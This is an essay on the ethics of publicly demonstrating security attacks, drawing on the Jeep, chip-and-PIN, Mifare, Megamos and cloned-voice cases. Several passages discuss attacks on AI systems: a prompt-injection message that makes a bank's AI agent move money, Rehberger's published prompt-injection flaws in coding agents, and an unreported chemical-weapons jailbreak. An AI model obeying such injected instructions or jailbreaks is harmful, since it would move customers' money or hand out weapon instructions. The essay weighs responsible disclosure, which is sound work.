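A public demonstration shows an attack succeeding live, on film or in the press. It is easiest to justify when written warnings have failed and the audience can act to protect itself, and hardest when it endangers passers-by or gives viewers an attack they can reuse. Many cases fall in between, and finders, makers and judges have disagreed about them.

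### What a demonstration adds to a written warning

Managers who read about a possible attack can tell themselves it would never work outside a laboratory. Carmakers reacted this way after the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of cars through a wired connection, dismissing the work because it required physical access. Miller told Scientific American, in *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*, that "we figured we'd have to show them you can do it remotely". In July 2015 they took control of a Jeep remotely while a journalist was driving it.

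A film also reaches customers and small firms that no private mailing list includes, and it makes delay more embarrassing for the maker. But it reaches more attackers too. The simple test for warnings, in which the expected loss is the attackers' chance of having the flaw multiplied by the share of firms still exposed, can show when the exchange is worthwhile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after a written warning attackers have a 50% chance of holding the flaw and 30% of banks protect themselves. The loss is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. If a film raises the attackers' chance to 70%, it does better only when

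0.7(1 − m) < 0.35,

which means that m, the share of banks that protect themselves, must exceed 50%. A film that frightens viewers without getting more banks to act makes things worse, because the loss rises to 0.49.

A demonstration of an AI flaw can also mislead, because a model may respond differently each time. Suppose the payment-reference message works in 12 of 200 attempts, or 6%. A film-maker who records 50 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.94⁵⁰), and viewers may never learn about the failures. Someone who tries it once on stage will probably fail, and the audience may wrongly conclude the agent is safe. An honest demonstration therefore has to state the number of attempts.

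### Six cases compared

Two of the cases below involved a scientific paper instead of a film, but they raised the same dispute over whether the public should see how an attack works.

| Case | Private notice | Target | Detail made public | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mifare transit card, 2008 | About seven months, to the maker and the Dutch government | A chip in transit cards and access passes | A scientific paper | The maker sued to stop publication and lost |
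| Chip-and-PIN cards, 2010 | Two months, to the card industry and regulators | Real card payments | A television film, and a paper with code | One bank had a partial fix within a year; thieves used a variant |
| Megamos car immobiliser, 2013 | Several months, to the chip's maker | A device that stops thieves starting cars | Nothing about the flaw at first | An English court blocked the paper |
| Jeep, 2015 | About nine months, to the carmaker | A moving car on a public road | A film and article, with code promised later | A recall of 1.4 million vehicles |
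| Cloned voice, 2023 | A request for comment | The journalist's own bank account | An article and recording | The bank defended its voice check |
| "Month of AI Bugs", 2025 | Varied, over 120 days in one case | AI agents that write software | Working examples | Some makers fixed the flaws, others hadn't by publication |

### Consequences and imitation

Anyone who judges a demonstration by its consequences has to count the criminals who learn from it. The chip-and-PIN case is the best documented example. In late 2009, researchers at the University of Cambridge found that a thief could use a stolen card in a shop without knowing its PIN. They sent their findings to industry and regulatory bodies in early December, but the university's *EMV PIN verification "wedge" vulnerability* records no reply except through press releases. The BBC's *Newsnight* was due to show the attack on 11 February 2010,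 according to *Chip and PIN is broken* (2010), a post on the researchers' blog, Light Blue Touchpaper.

The banks' trade body, the UK Cards Association, replied that "this complicated method will never present a real threat to our customers' cards". *Just how sophisticated will card fraud techniques become?* (Bentham's Gaze, 2015) contrasts that statement with a case from May 2011, when investigators caught criminals who had stolen cards in France and used a variant of the attack to shop in Belgium. *When Organized Crime Applies Academic Results* (Ferradi, Géraud and colleagues, 2015) describes about 40 forged cards, far neater than the laptop and circuit board the Cambridge team had used. In a talk with the same title, Ferradi put the loss at under €600,000 over 7,000 transactions, an average of less than €86 each.

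The Cambridge researchers had published their attack code in 2010, and Ferradi describes such criminals as "well aware of academic publications", so publication probably helped the thieves. How much it helped is unclear, because the researchers pointed out that criminals were already building more difficult devices to steal PINs. The banks also had more than a year between the private notice and the discovery of the fraud. If the issuers of the stolen cards had blocked the attack in that time, the forgeries would have been useless. The industry's confidence that criminals couldn't manage the attack seems to have done at least as much harm as the film.

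The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. An idea can be hazardous even without details, while specific data or a working template may let people carry out an idea they already had. Publicity can also make a known danger worse by drawing wrongdoers' attention to the ideas most worth their effort, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. By this account, a film without technical details can still help thieves, and broadcasting an attack can be harmful even if it is already in print.

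Bostrom also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can advertise it. In December 2010 the UK Cards Association wrote to Cambridge asking it to remove a thesis by a student, Omar Choudary, that described a hand-held device for examining card payments. The association called the thesis a "blueprint for building a device" to exploit the weakness, according to iTnews' *Bank lobby warns Cambridge over IT security thesis*. It also feared "nuisance attacks" and use by organised crime, according to Times Higher Education's *Scholars chip in with a defence of freedom*.

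Ross Anderson, who had helped discover the flaw, refused. In *Responsible disclosure and academic freedom* (Anderson, 2010), he wrote that the thesis contained nothing new about the flaw and didn't include the attack code, which his team had published months earlier. He said the device was mainly for defence, since merchants and customers could use it to check what a payment terminal was doing. He then reissued the thesis as a permanent university report to make it easier to find. The association's fear of organised crime was reasonable, as the Belgian fraud soon showed, but removing the thesis would have left the attack code online, and that code was more useful to criminals. The association's complaint also drew press attention to the thesis.

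### The right of exposed people to know

Cardholders couldn't repair their cards, but they could use the information to dispute losses. When a thief used this attack, the receipt and the bank's records showed a correct PIN, so the bank might refuse a refund by claiming that the customer had been careless or was lying. After the broadcast, a victim could point to evidence that the records might be wrong. In a second letter under the same title, Anderson (2011) claimed that the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service was still rejecting victims' complaints because of such records. He was an angry party to the dispute, and his letter doesn't establish how many people lost money this way. Still, it is much harder to defend keeping a weakness secret from people who are losing money because of it.

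In the Mifare case, a court directly considered the public's right to know. According to Radboud University Nijmegen (2008), its researchers told the Dutch government and NXP, the chip's maker, about the weakness in March 2008 and withheld the details until a conference in October. They sent NXP the paper in June. The Dutch trade paper Computable reported that the university offered to let an arbitrator decide the publication date, but NXP went to court instead.

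On 18 July the judge let the researchers publish. According to EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip*, the judge found that they had acted with due care and that a ban would violate their freedom of expression unless it met a pressing social need. The judge also reasoned that publication would help people guard against the weakness, and that any damage would come from NXP's deficient chip rather than from the paper.

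The argument about the chip settles who is to blame for the weakness, but not when to publish. Even if the maker is responsible for selling a bad chip, a finder can be responsible for telling thieves about it too early. According to Out-Law, NXP said that some users would need years to change their systems, so waiting seven months didn't protect everyone. But waiting for the slowest user would have left faster ones without the details they needed to judge their own risk.

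An English judge reached the opposite result in 2013. Three researchers wanted to publish a weakness in Megamos Crypto, which Volkswagen used in millions of cars. They had told the maker of the chip in November 2012, but Volkswagen learned of the planned paper only on 23 May 2013, less than three months before the conference. According to Communications of the ACM, the judge recognised the value of academic free speech but weighed it against "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". The researchers had declined Volkswagen's request for a version with parts removed, according to Silicon UK. The paper appeared in 2015 with a sentence missing.

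The rulings may differ partly because different judges made them, but the Megamos case also shows that notice can fail to reach the firm that needs it. If a finder tells only the maker of an AI model, the maker may get months to prepare while the banks that built agents on the model get weeks. If removing a sentence from the Megamos paper was enough to allow publication, the parties might have benefited from negotiating the level of detail two years earlier.

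The public's right to know is easier to reconcile with safety when people can act on the information. In *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice*, published in February 2023, the journalist Joseph Cox described playing a clone of his own voice to the telephone service of his bank, Lloyds. After he also entered his date of birth, the service gave him access to his balance and recent transactions. Lloyds said that voice login was optional and that it was confident in its wider defences. A customer who read the article could stop using voice login that day. Cox's one success was enough to disprove any claim that a recognised voice must belong to the customer, though it couldn't show how often clones would fool Lloyds or any other bank.

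### Danger to bystanders

The Jeep demonstration put other drivers at risk who gained nothing from it and had no chance to refuse. Miller and Valasek cut the car's transmission from miles away while Andy Greenberg of *Wired* magazine, who was cooperating with them, drove it on a highway near St. Louis. A heavy truck came up behind the slowing car. *Wired Jeep hack* (Hackett, 2015) reports that one viewer apparently called the police, and quotes the researcher Robert Graham's defence that the risk was small and the benefits very large.

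Graham's comparison leaves out a third choice. As Hackett suggested, the researchers could have shown the same attack without the trucks, in a deserted car park or on a test track. If a safer film would have been almost as persuasive, the benefits of the whole demonstration can't justify the extra danger. The researchers had to show that using the highway added enough to be worth the risk to strangers, and it is hard to see how they could have.

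The Menlo Report, the US Department of Homeland Security's 2012 ethical guidance for computer research, supports this objection. It sets out four principles: respect for persons, beneficence, justice, and respect for law and the public interest. Respect for persons covers people the research affects but does not study, such as the other drivers. Beneficence means seeking benefits while reducing harms, which favours the test track. Justice concerns who bears the burdens and who benefits. This counts in favour of the chip-and-PIN film, since victims of card fraud were bearing losses while banks benefited from customers' trust. Respect for law and the public interest includes being open about the work and accountable for it.

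Less dangerous demonstrations can also lack full consent. The UK Cards Association also complained that Choudary had made a no-PIN payment in a Cambridge shop without warning the merchant. Anderson replied that a French journalist had agreed to have their card used for television, that the journalist's account had paid the bill and that the merchant had received the money. Nobody lost anything, so this was far less serious than stopping a car in traffic. But the researchers could have asked the shop's owner first without telling the cashier, and the film would have been just as convincing.

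A bank's live AI agent raises the same problem. A finder who uses her own accounts protects other customers' money, but her test may set off a fraud alert and take up staff time, and the bank hasn't agreed to it. If she can't test a copy of the agent, a small test on her own account, as in Cox's case, may be the only way to show that the real service is vulnerable. Because the test is meant to provide that proof, she has a reason to stop as soon as she has it.

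The Jeep demonstration did get results. Fiat Chrysler had issued an update the week before the article, but owners had to install it from a memory stick or visit a dealer (Levin, *More disturbing details about the Jeep hack*, 2015). Two days after the article appeared on 21 July, the company filed a recall, and it also blocked the remote attack at network level, which protected owners without their having to do anything (MotorwayAmerica, *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million vehicles to install anti-hacking software*, 2015).

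The recall can't be credited to the film alone, because the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, had received the researchers' technical report on 20 July. The recall also took time. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016) shows that dealers and owners had fixed 537,305 vehicles by October 2015, about 38% of the total. *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows that this had risen to almost 99% by July 2017.

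Miller and Valasek planned to release their code in August 2015. NDTV reported that it wouldn't work on updated cars, but most of the cars evidently had no update by then, so it was the network block that made the release much less dangerous. For an AI flaw, the equivalent would be a restriction that the supplier applies to every bank's agent at once. A finder can release details more safely once that restriction is in place than when the supplier has only offered banks a new setting.

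### When the maker doesn't respond

When a maker doesn't answer a report, the finder has good reason to stop waiting for that maker. She still has a duty to the people an attack could hurt, who may not know that anyone wrote to the maker. For example, Barton-Cooper reported a chemical-weapons jailbreak to SpaceXAI and got no answer. About ten months after he sent the report, he and Gleave made the company's silence public without publishing the jailbreak, so readers learned that the reporting channel had failed but not how to get the instructions.

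Johann Rehberger went further in August 2025 with "Month of AI Bugs", a series on his blog *Embrace the Red*. Almost daily, he published flaws in AI agents that write and run software, many of them involving prompt injection. He reported the flaws to the makers first, and some released fixes. The maker of one agent, Devin, hadn't told him of a fix after more than 120 days, so he published. That is longer than most people who find software flaws wait. Developers using Devin had good reason to want the warning, because they could limit what it was able to reach. But they didn't need a working example to do that, and attackers could learn from the example too. The series also gave better evidence of a general weakness than a single film could, because it showed similar failures in many makers' products.

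A finder can also report a flaw to the maker's regulators. After the card industry said it had dealt with the no-PIN attack, Anderson's team tested a Barclays card in a Barclays terminal while a BBC crew filmed, and found that the attack worked again. Anderson told the association that his group would in future report payment flaws to the European Central Bank, national regulators and trusted contacts inside banks. Regulators can order a bank to act without revealing the flaw to thieves, so a finder should normally try them before a broadcaster. If they ignore her too, she can still go to the press.

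Finders often have mixed motives. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that when reporting channels fail, some people publish to gain attention, retaliate or force a quick fix, and that many jailbreakers post their findings on the social network X. They give the example of a researcher who published six Microsoft vulnerabilities, and treat the case as a warning to vendors that make legal threats or break promises. Money may also be a motive. Valasek worked for a security consultancy, and Choudary, as Anderson understood it, offered to sell his device to the industry. Makers have their own interests too, and banks that denied the card flaw stood to avoid paying refunds.

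A finder with a personal stake in publicizing a flaw may still be right about it, so motive is a better reason to check a demonstration for exaggeration than to dismiss it. A finder who wants attention benefits from hiding how often the attack failed, while one who wants a fix can show the attack and report the failures. Retaliation is the least defensible motive, because releasing a working attack to punish a maker mostly harms the maker's customers.

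### Where the arguments agree

These positions largely agree on some conditions for a demonstration. The finder should use her own accounts or targets whose owners have consented, because respecting people's right to know doesn't require endangering a stranger. She should give private notice first, which reduces the harm and which the Dutch court took as a sign of care. The audience should be able to act on what it learns, so that the demonstration protects people more than it alarms them. The film should leave out anything viewers could reuse, since they can usually see that an attack works without seeing how to repeat it.

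A demonstration of the payment-reference weakness could meet all of these. The finder would warn the supplier and the banks, then film a copy of the agent moving one pound between two test accounts. She would blur the message, state that it worked in 12 of 200 attempts, and tell viewers to ask their bank to turn off transfers by the agent. An independent witness, such as a journalist or a regulator's engineer, could check the blurred message so that viewers wouldn't have to rely on her word.

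None of the older cases meets every condition. The chip-and-PIN researchers gave notice but released code, and the Jeep researchers gave long notice but used a public road. Cox used his own account but did not delay publication to give his bank time to act. That was less of a problem than it would be for a new flaw, because the danger of cloned voices was already known and the bank could turn off the voice check.

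The positions differ most when no fix exists. People who put consequences first would usually oppose demonstrating an attack that nobody can stop. Those who stress the right to know may reply that customers are entitled to decide whether to keep using an unsafe service. The two sides have less reason to disagree about prompt injection and cloned voices, because people can limit the harm even though neither problem has been solved. A bank can restrict what an AI agent is allowed to do or stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, and a family can agree to call back on a known number when someone who sounds like a relative asks for money.

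The risk of a public demonstration is much larger for a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon. Watching the demonstration wouldn't help people protect themselves, and a film of it could encourage some to look for the method. A closed demonstration for the maker and government specialists shows the proof to people who might be able to act. If they do nothing, supporters of disclosure would let the finder tell the public that the safeguard fails, while people with a stricter view of information hazards might object even to that. Telling the public without showing the attack seems the better choice in most such cases, since voters and customers can press for action, but it gives them less proof than a demonstration would.
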